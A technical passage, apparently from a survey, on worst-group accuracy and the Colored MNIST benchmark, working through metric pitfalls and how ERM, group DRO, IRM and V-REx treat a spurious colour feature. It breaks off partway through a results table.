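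Under this rule, differences must also be large on some image benchmarks. For the five-colour version of Colored MNIST, Garg and colleagues list a WGA of 78.5% for group DRO, with a spread of 4.5 points. If that spread is the standard deviation between runs, two methods with the same spread would have to differ by more than 12 points for a single run of each to separate them.

*GRIT* (2025) is an example of more careful reporting. The researchers trained each method with the same ten seeds, took the difference in WGA for each seed, and computed a 95% interval from the ten differences. Their method beat ERM by 47.2 points, with an interval from 42.6 to 51.9. Its advantage over a closer rival in one comparison was 1.3 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 3.0, so the two may be equally good. They also state that the interval covers variation between training runs but not in the test examples,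 which were the same throughout. Readers need to know both kinds of uncertainty, as well as the name and size of the worst group.

Papers should also state whether they take the minimum over groups before or after averaging over runs. Suppose one run scores 80% and 90% on two groups, and a second run scores 90% and 80%. Taking the minimum first gives 80%, which is the worst-group accuracy a user can expect from one trained model. Averaging first gives 85%, which reflects whether the training method consistently fails the same group.

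### Companion figures

WGA usually appears next to an average. Because the Waterbirds test set is balanced across backgrounds and the training set is not, Sagawa and colleagues report an *adjusted average*, which weights each group's test accuracy by its share of the training data:

A_adj = Σ_g π_g^train · A_g

A classifier might score 99% on landbirds on land, 95% on waterbirds on water, 80% on landbirds on water and 65% on waterbirds on land. Its plain average over the test set would be 87.4%, while its adjusted average would be 97.0%.

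The *gap* is the average minus the WGA. For the same classifier, it is 32 points with the adjusted average and 22 with the plain one, so a gap means little unless the paper says which average it used. The gap can also shrink because the average falls, and a classifier that guessed at random would have no gap. Sagawa and colleagues tried a version of group DRO that puts extra emphasis on fitting small groups. On Waterbirds, it cut the gap from 12.0 to 3.2 points. WGA rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, which accounts for 5.9 points of the reduction, and a fall in the average accounts for the other 2.9.

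*Worst-class accuracy* is the lowest accuracy over all labels:

WCA = min_y A_y

where A_y is the accuracy on all test examples with label y. It requires no knowledge of the spurious feature, which is why researchers also use it to select models when they have no group labels. Each class is a mixture of its groups, so WCA cannot be lower than WGA on the same data, and it can be much higher. The example classifier has a WCA of 80% on the balanced test set, because it gets 95% of one half of the waterbirds right and 65% of the other. With the training proportions, its WCA would be 93.5%. In the environment where colour disagrees with the label 10% of the time, the colour-only classifier has a WCA of 90% and a WGA of 0%. Worst-class accuracy therefore works best as a warning sign when the test data contain many exceptions.

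### When the groups are unlabelled or wrong

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, object that group labels are expensive and sometimes do not match the biases a model has learned. If testers grouped the coloured images by label and line thickness, and thickness was unrelated to colour, the colour-only classifier would score about 90% in every group of the first environment. Its WGA would therefore also be about 90%, which would not reveal its reliance on colour.

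The result also depends on how finely people divide the data. Dividing a group can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. If a classifier gets 65% of the waterbirds on land right, it might get 85% of the ducks but only 45% of the gulls, which people would see only if they separated the species. But dividing the data too finely makes the measure meaningless, since a group of one misclassified image has an accuracy of 0%. Two WGAs are therefore comparable only if they use the same list of groups. OODSelect, a method that searches test data for subsets where models fail, has found some that no list of groups included.

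Errors in the group labels distort measured accuracy most in rare groups, so even a few can hide a failure. Suppose that colour disagrees with the label for 10% of the images, and that the recorded colour is wrong for a random 5% of all images. Then 9.5% of the dataset is correctly recorded as disagreeing, and 4.5% is wrongly recorded as disagreeing. The colour-only classifier gets the wrongly recorded images right, so its measured accuracy in these groups is 4.5/14, or 32%, instead of 0%.

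In one experiment, group DRO kept most of its advantage over ERM when trained with imprecise groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained it on CelebA without gender labels. Instead, they used a related attribute, whether the person was wearing lipstick, and four irrelevant ones, such as whether the person was smiling. Together with hair colour, these made 64 groups. On the four original groups, the model had a WGA of 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with the right attribute and 37.8% for ERM. The researchers needed the correct groups for the test data to measure this.

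When there are no group labels, a model's mistakes can help identify the minority groups. Garg and colleagues calculate that if 95% of birds are on their usual background and a classifier follows the background 98% of the time, the minority groups will account for about 72% of its errors but only 5% of the data. Their method repeatedly separates the training examples that the model gets right from those it gets wrong, then trains the model to recognise the resulting groups. The lowest validation accuracy over the predicted groups serves as a substitute for WGA. On Waterbirds, the branch for difficult landbirds captured 82% of the landbirds on water, and the branch for difficult waterbirds captured 74% of the waterbirds on land. They found that the substitute tracked true WGA closely on their benchmarks. But the method assumes that the minority groups are harder to learn, and does not isolate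 them otherwise.

Another approach specifies a minimum group size instead of a list of groups. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) estimates the expected loss for different kinds of examples and averages it over the worst fraction α of the data, such as the worst 5% when α = 0.05. It also derives confidence intervals for this average that are exact for large samples. The user has to choose α and the features that describe the examples, and the method misses failures that these features do not capture.

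Even when group labels are correct, a group may look different in future. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* argues that the training images of a small minority group may represent that group poorly. A group with 56 training images, for instance, could happen to include few gulls. WGA accounts for any change in the proportions of the groups, but not for a change in the mix of species within a group.

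### Does a minimum discard too much?

WGA is a minimum, so it depends only on the worst group and can rank classifiers oddly. Suppose classifier A scores 60% in all four groups, while classifier B scores 59% in one and 95% in the other three. WGA ranks A above B, although B is 35 points better in three groups and only one point worse in the fourth.

The usual reply is that WGA is a guarantee rather than a summary. It is the highest accuracy a user can count on when the mix of groups is unknown. It also suits cases where the groups are made up of people and better results for some do not make up for failing others. Reporting the average as well would show that B is better overall.

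The guarantee is less useful when people know something about the proportions. If B's weak group never makes up more than 20% of the data, B's accuracy cannot fall below 87.8%, while A's stays at 60%. The framework in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation* can use such knowledge through a parameter that limits how far the proportions can move from those in training. The researchers remove the limit in their experiments because the test proportions are normally assumed to be completely unknown in benchmarks of this kind.

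The minimum is also noisier when there are many groups. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) combined 20 subjects with 20 visual styles to build image datasets with up to 400 groups. They propose tuning models on the M worst groups instead of the single worst. When there were many groups, this led to a better final WGA than tuning on WGA itself, probably because a score based on several groups depends less on chance.

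## How Colored MNIST and its variants are built

Colored MNIST has two features relevant to the label, the shape of a handwritten digit and its colour, and the experimenter sets how often each one predicts the label correctly. Arjovsky and colleagues built it to test IRM, using MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9. The task is to tell low digits from high ones. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in the training data, but it usually predicts the wrong label in the test data.

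### The 2019 recipe

The recipe has four steps for each image:

1. Assign a preliminary label, which is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which counts as the right answer in both training and testing.
3. Copy the final label to get a colour code, then flip the code with probability p. In the two training environments p is 0.2 and 0.1, and in the test environment it is 0.9.
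4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

A handwritten 7 has a preliminary label of 1. If step 2 flips that label to 0, the 7 has a 90% chance of being green, the colour that goes with label 0, in the second training environment. A classifier that relied on shape would get this image wrong, while one that relied on colour would probably get it right. In the test environment, the same 7 would have a 90% chance of being red.

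*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt the dataset with 30,000 images in each training environment and 10,000 in the test environment. The environments differ only in p. Colour predicts the label correctly for 80% and 90% of the images in the two training environments and 10% in the test environment, while the digit does so for 75% in all three. The mix of digits and the proportions of the two labels also stay the same. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a rival family of methods can therefore solve the task, but would fail if the mix of digits changed too.

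Step 3 copies the final label rather than the preliminary one, so colour carries information about which labels were flipped, which the digit's shape does not. If colour followed the preliminary label, it would be a noisy copy of what the digit already shows. It would match the final label for 67.5% of the pooled training images, compared with 75% for the digit, and would add nothing once the digit was known.

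### An image as two bits

Only two binary features of an image help predict its label: whether the digit is low or high, and whether it is red or green. Other details of the handwriting don't help, because the flips are random. The expected scores can therefore be calculated without training a network.

If the two training environments are equally large, colour matches the label for 85% of the pooled training images. Errors in colour are independent of errors in the digit, so the shares multiply:

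| Which features point to the right label? | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Digit and colour | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Digit only | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Colour only | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Neither | 3.75% | 22.5% |

When the digit and colour indicate the same label, predicting that label maximises training accuracy. They disagree for 32.5% of the training images (the two middle rows), and colour is right for 21.25/32.5 of those, or about 65%. The classifier with the highest training accuracy therefore uses only colour, and its accuracy is 85% on the training data and 10% on the test data.

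Training on one environment alone would not help, because colour predicts the label better than digit shape does in both. When the two features disagree, colour is right 57% of the time in the first environment and 75% in the second. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues trained a network with ERM on each environment separately and got test accuracies of 10.9% and 10.1%.

Colour alone is enough to choose the best label, but the digit helps a model set its confidence. When digit and colour indicate the same label, that label is right 94% of the time. When they disagree, the label indicated by colour is right 65% of the time. ERM normally minimises a loss that rewards well-placed confidence. With the logistic loss, the lowest possible average is 0.42 using only colour and 0.35 using both features. Training by ERM therefore favours learning the digits, even though a perfectly trained network would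 still always choose the label indicated by colour.

### What the flipped labels do

The 25% of flipped labels may look like a needless complication, but without them the best classifier on the training data would be the one that reads the digits. Let η be the share of flipped labels and q the share of training images whose colour does not match the label. When digit and colour disagree, the probability that colour is right is

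η(1 − q) / [ η(1 − q) + (1 − η)q ]

This is above one half exactly when η is greater than q. In the pooled training data q is 0.15, so with 25% of the labels flipped, the best classifier uses colour. If only 10% were flipped, the best classifier would use the digit and score 90% in every environment, including the test environment. With no flips it would score 100%.

A variant from Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, allows a direct comparison. In their selection-bias version, each digit gets a random colour and keeps its correct label. They then keep an image with a probability that depends on whether its colour matches the label. The probabilities for matching images are 0.9 and 0.8 in the two training environments and 0.1 in the test environment, and for the other images they are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. What remains has the same mix of digits, colours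 and labels as the 2019 recipe would give without step 2. They trained networks with ERM on both versions, and their error rates correspond to these test accuracies:

| Training images | 25% of labels flipped | No labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22.0% | 52.7% |
| 5,000 | 24.8% | 76.1% |
| 10,000 | 25.3% | 84.2% |
| 30,000 | 30.1% | 90.1% |
| 60,000 | 28.0% | 91.9% |

Without flipped labels, ERM relies heavily on colour when data are scarce but mostly stops doing so when they are plentiful. With flipped labels, sixty times as much data raises the score by only six points. A network that follows colour has missed the best solution to its training problem in the selection-bias version, but has found it in the original, where more data of the same kind would not change that solution. Any method that does well on the original must therefore accept lower training accuracy than it could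 reach, which requires some information besides the pooled data. One source of that information is the difference between the two training environments, since colour is more reliable in one than in the other.

The test labels contain flips too, and a digit's shape doesn't show whether its label was flipped. A classifier that uses only the digit can therefore be expected to score at most 75%, give or take half a point by chance in a test set of 10,000 images. A model that predicts the opposite of what the colour suggests scores 90%, so a result clearly above 75% is a warning sign that the model is using colour.

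### The original results

Arjovsky and colleagues trained a small fully connected network with ERM and with IRM. For comparison, they also trained one with ERM on greyscale images, where it could not use colour. The figures are means over ten runs, with standard deviations:

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% ± 0.2 | 17.1% ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8% ± 0.9 | 66.9% ± 2.5 |
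| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% ± 0.2 | 73.0% ± 0.4 |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Ideal digit-only model | 75% | 75% |

The first three rows are measurements and the last two are calculations. ERM's training score is 2.4 points above the 85% that any general rule could reach. The training sets are far too large for that gap to be chance, so the network must have memorised some of the exceptions. The greyscale model scores two points below the ideal, presumably because it misreads some digits.

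A test score gives a rough measure of how much a model relies on colour. Suppose a model follows the colour on a share s of the images, chosen at random, and reads the digit correctly on the rest. Its test accuracy is then 10s + 75(1 − s) per cent, so

s = (75 − test accuracy) / 65

This gives a reliance of 89% for ERM and 12% for IRM. But the formula counts every lost point as reliance on colour, so it would give random guessing a reliance of 38%, even though guessing doesn't use colour.

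The training score helps to separate the two. Let a be a model's accuracy on images whose colour matches the label, and b its accuracy on the others. The matching images make up 85% of the training data and 10% of the test data, so the training accuracy is 0.85a + 0.15b and the test accuracy is 0.10a + 0.90b. Subtracting one from the other gives

a − b = (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 0.75

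The difference a − b is 100 points for a model that uses only colour and zero for one that ignores it, however poorly it recognises digits. It is 94 points for ERM, 5 for IRM and less than 1 for the greyscale model. So only part of IRM's shortfall comes from using colour, and the rest from recognising digits less well. The estimate for ERM is slightly too high because memorised images inflate its training score.

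The difference can also be negative. *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2022) proposed a training method and tested three forms of it on the original set-up. The form with the best test score reached 73.8%, close to the ceiling, but only 65.6% on the training data. That makes a − b about −11 points, which suggests that the model had learned to use colour slightly in reverse. When the researchers removed the colour from the test images, the score fell to 70.0%, which supports this interpretation because a model that ignored colour would have scored about the same.

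### Other ways for colour to predict the label

In the original Colored MNIST, the label determines the colour. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues object that many real datasets don't work like this. When people label existing photographs, for example, the label can't affect the background. Besides the selection-bias version, they built one in which colour and label have a common cause.

In this *confounded* version, an image gets one colour if step 2 flipped its label and the other if it did not, with error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 in the training environments and 0.9 in the test environment. If the two labels are equally common, colour alone does not help predict the label, because both labels are equally likely to be the result of a flip. Colour is useful only together with the digit. The best rule for the training data is to read the digit and reverse the answer if the colour indicates a flip. This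 rule is right for 90% and 80% of the images in the two training environments, and for 10% in the test environment.

A network therefore has to learn the digits before it can exploit the colour, so its ability to read digits doesn't show that it is robust. The researchers report test errors of about 70% for ERM and 45% for IRM, the latter barely better than guessing. They suggest that correlations of this kind may take more data to overcome. They also describe a hybrid in which a random draw decides whether each image's colour depends on the label or on the flip.

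### More environments

DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets for comparing training methods, includes a version of Colored MNIST that uses the same probabilities but splits the data and tests models differently. It divides all 70,000 images among three environments, where colour matches the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. It tests on each environment in turn after training on the other two, and the main result is the average of the three scores.

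In the two-bit calculation, if the 90% environment is the test, the training environments are those with 80% and 10%. Colour matches the label for only 45% of the pooled training images, so the best classifier uses the digit and should score 75%. The same holds when the 80% environment is the test. Only testing on the 10% environment repeats the original problem, with an expected score of 10%. The expected average is about 53%, and Ramé and colleagues list 51.5% for ERM under one way of choosing settings. That figure averages two scores above 70% and one of 10%, although it is close to what random guessing would score on a task with two labels.

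DomainBed also uses a convolutional network, images of a different shape and much smaller batches (the sets of images processed before each update). Ramé and colleagues give a batch size of 25,000 for the original set-up, compared with a default of 64 per environment in DomainBed. This could matter for methods that compare environments. A batch of 64 is expected to contain 6.4 mismatched colours in one training environment and 12.8 in the other, but the difference has a standard deviation of 4, so it will be hard to detect in many batches. In batches of 25,000, the expected numbers are 2,500 and 5,000, and random variation is too small to obscure the difference. Ramé and colleagues found that averaging their measurements over successive batches greatly improved their method's score on the reversed environment, and they suspect that small batches were the reason.

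Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, added a fourth environment to this version in two different ways. In one experiment, colour matched the label for 70% of the images in the new environment, the same direction as in ordinary training. In the other, it matched for only 20%, the same direction as in the test. The table shows what happened when the researchers tested ERM on the environment with 10% matching colours and trained it on all the others:

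| Colour matches in the training environments | Pooled training data | Expected from the best training classifier | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80% | 85% | 10% | 26.5% |
| 90%, 80%, 70% | 80% | 10% | 16.3% |
| 90%, 80%, 20% | 63% | 75% | 52.6% |

All three ERM scores come from oracle selection, which uses validation data from the test environment, so they are higher than they would be otherwise. The calculation correctly predicts the direction of the change. Adding an environment with a familiar correlation doesn't help, because colour still predicts the label better than the digit does. Adding one with a reversed correlation brings colour's reliability in the pooled data below 75%, so even ERM then does best by using the digit.

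ERM still fell 22 points short of the expected 75%. Group DRO, which here minimises the loss of the worst training environment, reached 71.4% on the same data, so the digits were readable. The two-bit calculation describes the best classifier on the training data, and a network may end training some way from it. The experiment also shows how much depends on which environments the experimenter includes in training. In the original, a method has to detect that colour is unreliable from the difference between 80% and 90%, whereas adding the 20% environment puts the reversal itself in the training data.

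### More labels, other colours and other pictures

Several versions keep all ten digits as separate labels. In the one that accompanies Learning from Failure, a 2020 training method, each digit has its own colour, but 5% or less of the training images have a colour that does not match the digit. Biased MNIST, also from 2020, is similar but colours the background instead of the digit. Neither version flips any labels, and colour is unrelated to the digit in the usual test data.

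These versions are closer to Waterbirds than to the original Colored MNIST. The shape fully determines the label, so when ERM fails, the cause must be simplicity bias or another effect of how networks learn. The test is also milder because the correlation disappears instead of reversing, so a model that uses only colour scores 10% on ten labels, the same as random guessing.

Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift*, also call their dataset "colored MNIST", but it has little in common with the 2019 one. They use only the digits 5, 6 and 9. A "colour" is a list of 50 random numbers by which they multiply the image. In training, each digit always appears in one of two colours of its own and no labels are flipped, so colour and shape both predict the label perfectly. The three evaluation sets use the training colours on their usual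 digits, six new colours, and the training colours on the wrong digits. An ordinary network scored 100% on the first set, was sometimes better than chance on the second, and was always worse than chance on the third.

The researchers also tried IRM on a version with two labels, dividing the training data into environments in two ways. In the first, each label had a single colour in each environment. In the second, each label's two colours occurred in a ratio of 60 to 40 in one environment and 40 to 60 in the other. IRM did no better than ERM in either case, perhaps because every colour belonged to one label in every environment. The link between colour and label therefore never varied, and nothing in the data showed that colour was less reliable than shape. IRM's result on the original dataset depends on environments between which this link varies.

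Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues kept all the probabilities of the 2019 recipe and changed the pictures. One dataset has clothing and footwear from Fashion-MNIST, and another has circles and squares from dSprites, a set of simple drawn shapes. A third uses Fashion-MNIST again but replaces colour with a small square of noise, placed in the top left or bottom right corner. As two bits, all of these are identical to Colored MNIST, so the best training classifier should score 10% on each test. ERM's results were less uniform:

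| Pictures | Spurious feature | ERM, test | ERM without the spurious feature, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Colour | 10.5% | 71.4% |
| Circles and squares | Colour | 10.0% | 67.0% |
| Clothing and footwear | Colour | 22.5% | 74.7% |
| Clothing and footwear | Position of a noise patch | 20.1% | 74.7% |

ERM relied less on the spurious feature where the core feature was easier to learn, as the last column indicates. With clothing and footwear, a network without the spurious feature came within half a point of the ceiling, and ERM scored about twice as high as on the other two. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that a low score on Colored MNIST depends partly on the difficulty of the digits, not just on the probabilities. In *SpuCoMNIST*, a synthetic dataset from *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (2023), users can adjust how hard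 the spurious feature is to learn and add noise to the labels or the features.

### Scoring by groups

Colored MNIST can also serve as a group benchmark like Waterbirds. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced SubpopBench, which compares 20 training methods on groups defined by a label and an attribute. The paper's 12 datasets do not include Colored MNIST, but the same definition applies, with colour as the attribute. If the labels are equally common, the two groups with matching colours each make up 42.5% of the pooled training data, and the two with mismatched colours each make up 7.5%. In the test environment, these shares are 5% and 45%. The results in the original table imply that the ERM model's accuracy on images with mismatched colours is about 8%, so its worst-group accuracy is at most that.

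Yang and colleagues measure the strength of a spurious correlation by the *normalised mutual information* between attribute and label, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. It is about 0.39 for the pooled training data of Colored MNIST and 0.67 for Waterbirds, calculated from the group sizes. ERM does far worse on Colored MNIST despite the weaker correlation, partly because a quarter of the labels contradict the digit, while in Waterbirds the bird almost always reliably indicates the label. Yang and colleagues also define a spurious correlation as one that is absent from the test data, but in the Colored MNIST test data it is reversed, which is why ERM can score far below chance.

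### Why the scores are not comparable

The expected scores differ widely among the versions:

| Version | Number of labels | Labels flipped | Colour-only model, test | Ideal shape-only model, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 25% | 10% | 75% |
| Selection bias | 2 | None | 10% | 100% |
| Confounded | 2 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Three digits, colours on the wrong digits | 3 | None | 0% | 100% |
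| Ten digits, colours unrelated to labels | 10 | None | 10% | 100% |

A test score of 60% would be fairly good on the original Colored MNIST, where it corresponds to following colour on 23% of the images. The same calculation gives 44% for the selection-bias version. A score of 10% means complete reliance on colour in the original, but a network that had learned nothing would get the same score on ten digits. A method that reached 90% on ten digits could match that score on the original only by using colour in reverse.

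ERM's test accuracy varies even with the same recipe. Arjovsky and colleagues measured 17.1%, while Ramé and colleagues got 14.0% when they reran the original set-up. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues got 10.5%, and Ahuja, Wang and colleagues got 28.0% with 60,000 training images. The last group trained ERM for 100 passes through the data to make sure it converged. This may have given the network more time to memorise flipped labels, which would make its predictions on new images more erratic and move a score of 10% towards 50%. ERM's test score can therefore rise because of overfitting, without the network using the digit any better.

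Reports also differ in what they average. ERM scores 17.1% in the original table, on the reversed environment alone, and 51.5% in DomainBed's format, averaged over three test environments. A new method reported to score 55% on "Colored MNIST" would look like a large improvement over the first figure but a small one over the second.

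## What training methods do with the colour

In the pooled training images of Colored MNIST, colour predicts 85% of the labels correctly and the digit only 75%. Nothing in the images and labels alone favours the digit, so to learn it a method needs something more, such as a record of each image's environment or colour, or an assumption about which feature a network learns first. The table gives each method's expected test accuracy in the two-bit model, where an image is just a low or high digit in red or green, if the method finds the best solution to its own training problem.

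| Method | Extra information | Expected test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 10% |
| Group DRO, environments as groups | Environment of each image | 10% |
| Group DRO, label and colour as groups | Colour of each image | 75% |
| IRM | Environment of each image | 75% |
| Risk extrapolation (V-REx) | Environment of each image | 75% |
| Group inference | Assumption that a first network relies on colour | 75% |
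| Last-layer retraining | Extra data in which colour is unrelated to the label | 75% |

### Group DRO depends on the groups

Group DRO replaces the average loss over all examples with the highest average loss in any group:

minimise over θ:  max over g of (1/n_g) · Σ_{i in g} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g. The algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues introduced keeps a weight for each group. At each step it takes an example, raises the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows with the loss, and adjusts the network in proportion to the weight. Groups with high losses therefore come to dominate training. The running time differs from ERM's by less than 5%.

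The formula does not define a group, and on Colored MNIST the definition decides the outcome:

| Groups | Colour-only classifier, worst group | Digit-only classifier, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| The two training environments | 80% | 75% |
| The four combinations of label and colour | 0% | 75% |

When the groups are the training environments, group DRO learns to rely on colour, because even in the environment where colour is less reliable, it predicts the label more accurately than the digit does. Arjovsky and colleagues proved more generally that, under some regularity conditions, a classifier that minimises the worst environment's error is also a stationary point of ordinary training on some weighted mix of the environments. Group DRO can therefore do little that reweighting could not. In any mix of these two environments, colour matches between 80% and 90% of the labels, so it remains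 more accurate than the digit.

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, measured a test accuracy of 22.3% for this version of group DRO and 17.1% for ERM. The same argument explains why group DRO reached 71.4% when Salaudeen and Koyejo added a training environment with only 20% matching colours. The added environment lowered the worst-case accuracy of predicting from colour to 20%, well below the 75% from predicting by digit.

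When the groups are defined by label and colour, the digit-only classifier scores 75% in all four, and no classifier can do better on its worst group. Among red images, for example, the digit is the only clue to the label, and any change to the classifier that raises accuracy for one label lowers it for the other by at least as much. But training with these groups requires knowing the colour of every training image.

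### Why group DRO also needs regularisation

Even the right groups may not help if a network memorises its training data, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are a spurious sign that the two sentences contradict each other. They compared standard training with strong *regularisation*, which keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly. They regularised either by penalising squared weights much more heavily or by stopping training early.

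| Worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, ERM | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Standard training, group DRO | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Large weight penalty, ERM | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Large weight penalty, group DRO | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Early stopping, ERM | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Early stopping, group DRO | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

With standard training, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points on Waterbirds but made almost no difference on MultiNLI and none on CelebA. With strong regularisation, the gains were large on all three. Regularisation mostly lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy, because a network that can't fit everything reduces its average loss most by fitting the large groups rather than the small ones. With each method tuned separately, group DRO beat ERM by 28, 41 and 11 points.

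Letting the group weights change during training also matters. On MultiNLI, sampling all groups equally often gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, slightly below ERM. Equal sampling seems to have put too much weight on the rarest group and too little on the others.

Regularisation leaves some overfitting, mostly in small groups. On Waterbirds, with the large penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data in the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group, which gives small groups extra priority. With C = 2, the best value on their validation data, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

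### Invariant risk minimisation

IRM uses the environments differently. It divides a classifier into a representation Φ, which turns an image into features, and a final classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues state the training problem as

minimise over Φ and w:  Σ_e R^e(w ∘ Φ)

subject to:  w has the lowest possible risk on top of Φ in every training environment e

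where w ∘ Φ means applying Φ and then w. The first line is ordinary training. The second excludes any representation for which different environments would need different final classifiers. In the two-bit model, the possibilities are easy to check:

| Features that Φ keeps | Correct confidence, first environment | Correct confidence, second environment | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | Yes |
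| Digit | 75% | 75% | Yes |
| Colour | 80% | 90% | No |
| Digit and colour, when they agree | 92% | 96% | No |

The digit gives a lower loss than no features, so IRM uses the digit. This depends on a loss that rewards correct confidence. If only the predicted label counted, "follow the colour" would be the best rule for colour in both environments, so the constraint would allow it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) proved in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that, in the two-bit model, any two environments with different colour reliability are enough for the constraint to rule out every predictor except the digit-only one and one that is always undecided.

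The constrained problem is hard to solve for a neural network, because checking each candidate Φ requires a separate minimisation in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraint with a penalty, which gives the practical version, IRMv1:

minimise over Φ:  Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R^e(w · Φ)‖² ],  with the gradient taken at w = 1

Here Φ produces the prediction, and w is a number that multiplies it. The first term is the usual loss. The second term measures how much the loss in one environment would change if every prediction became slightly more or less confident. It is zero if the overall level of confidence is right in that environment. λ sets the weight of the second term.

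Suppose a classifier uses only colour and gives the indicated label a probability of 85%, the best single value for the pooled data. It is too confident in the first environment and not confident enough in the second. With the logistic loss, the gradients in the two environments are 0.087 and −0.087, so the IRMv1 penalty, the sum of their squares, is 0.015. A digit-only classifier with a confidence of 75% has no penalty, but its loss summed over the two environments is 1.12, compared with 0.85 for the colour-only classifier. The penalty weight λ therefore has to be at least about 19 for the digit-only classifier to have the lower IRMv1 objective.

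Fixing w at 1 stops the network from reducing the penalty towards zero by shrinking Φ and enlarging w to match, which would leave every prediction unchanged. Invariant Risk Minimization also considers penalising the distance between w and the best final classifier in each environment. In its numerical example, this distance jumps at exactly the desired solution, where the representation ignores X₂, because the best final classifier puts an ever larger weight on X₂ as the representation's dependence on it approaches zero.

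### Risk extrapolation

V-REx, the method that Krueger and colleagues propose, compares the losses themselves:

minimise over θ:  Σ_e R^e(θ) + β · Var(R^1(θ), …, R^m(θ))

The variance is zero when all m training environments have the same loss. A colour-only classifier is wrong for 20% of the images in one environment and 10% in the other, while a digit-only classifier is wrong for 25% in both. If these error rates stand in for the losses, the variance is 0.0025 for colour and zero for the digit. The errors add up to 0.30 for colour and 0.50 for the digit, so the digit-only classifier has the lower V-REx objective when β exceeds 80. If colour were equally reliable in both environments, both variances would be zero, and minimising the V-REx objective would yield the colour-only classifier, as ERM does.

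If a classifier has the same expected loss in both training environments, it will have that loss in the test environment too. This is because the expected loss in this model changes along a straight line as mismatched colours become more common, and equal losses at two points mean the line is flat. For the colour-only classifier with a confidence of 85%, the loss rises from 0.34 with 10% mismatched colours to 0.51 with 20%, and continuing the line to the test environment's 90% gives 1.72.

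Group DRO considers weighted averages of the training environments, with weights between 0 and 1, so it only covers cases with 10% to 20% mismatched colours. MM-REx, a related method, also allows negative weights. Weights of 8 on the first environment and −7 on the second give 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90% mismatched colours, the same share as in the test environment.

Krueger and colleagues tested these methods on Colored MNIST with the settings from the original IRM experiment, and they list the earlier results for comparison. The last column is again the difference between accuracy on images with matching and mismatched colours, calculated from the other two columns.

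| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Reliance on colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% | 4 points |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% | 5 points |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% | 8 points |
| Group DRO over environments | 88.9% | 22.3% | 89 points |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% | 94 points |

The first three are too close to rank, given standard deviations of 0.9 to 2.5 points in their test scores.

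IRM and V-REx can give different results when environments differ only in how noisy they are. In the earlier example with X₁ and X₂, IRM accepts the rule that predicts Y from X₁ alone, but V-REx penalises it because its mean squared error is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Krueger and colleagues found that V-REx did badly on tasks of this kind.

V-REx did better than IRM when the mix of images also differed between the training environments. Three versions of Colored MNIST tested this by varying the mix of classes, digits or shades of colour. When the imbalance was severe, IRM never beat random guessing in 340 random combinations of settings per version. V-REx beat random guessing in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the trials.

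### A case where practical IRM does worse than ERM

The penalty in IRMv1 is weaker than the constraint it replaces because it measures only whether the overall level of confidence is right in each environment, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether a predictor that depends on the environment could do well on both terms of the objective, and Kamath and colleagues found one in the two-bit model.

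In their example, 10% of the labels contradict the digit. The colour contradicts the label for 20% of the images in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. Labels are +1 and −1, and the loss is half the squared difference between prediction and label. The table shows how strongly each solution predicts the label that the digit indicates, depending on whether the colour agrees:

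| Method | Colour agrees | Colour disagrees | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
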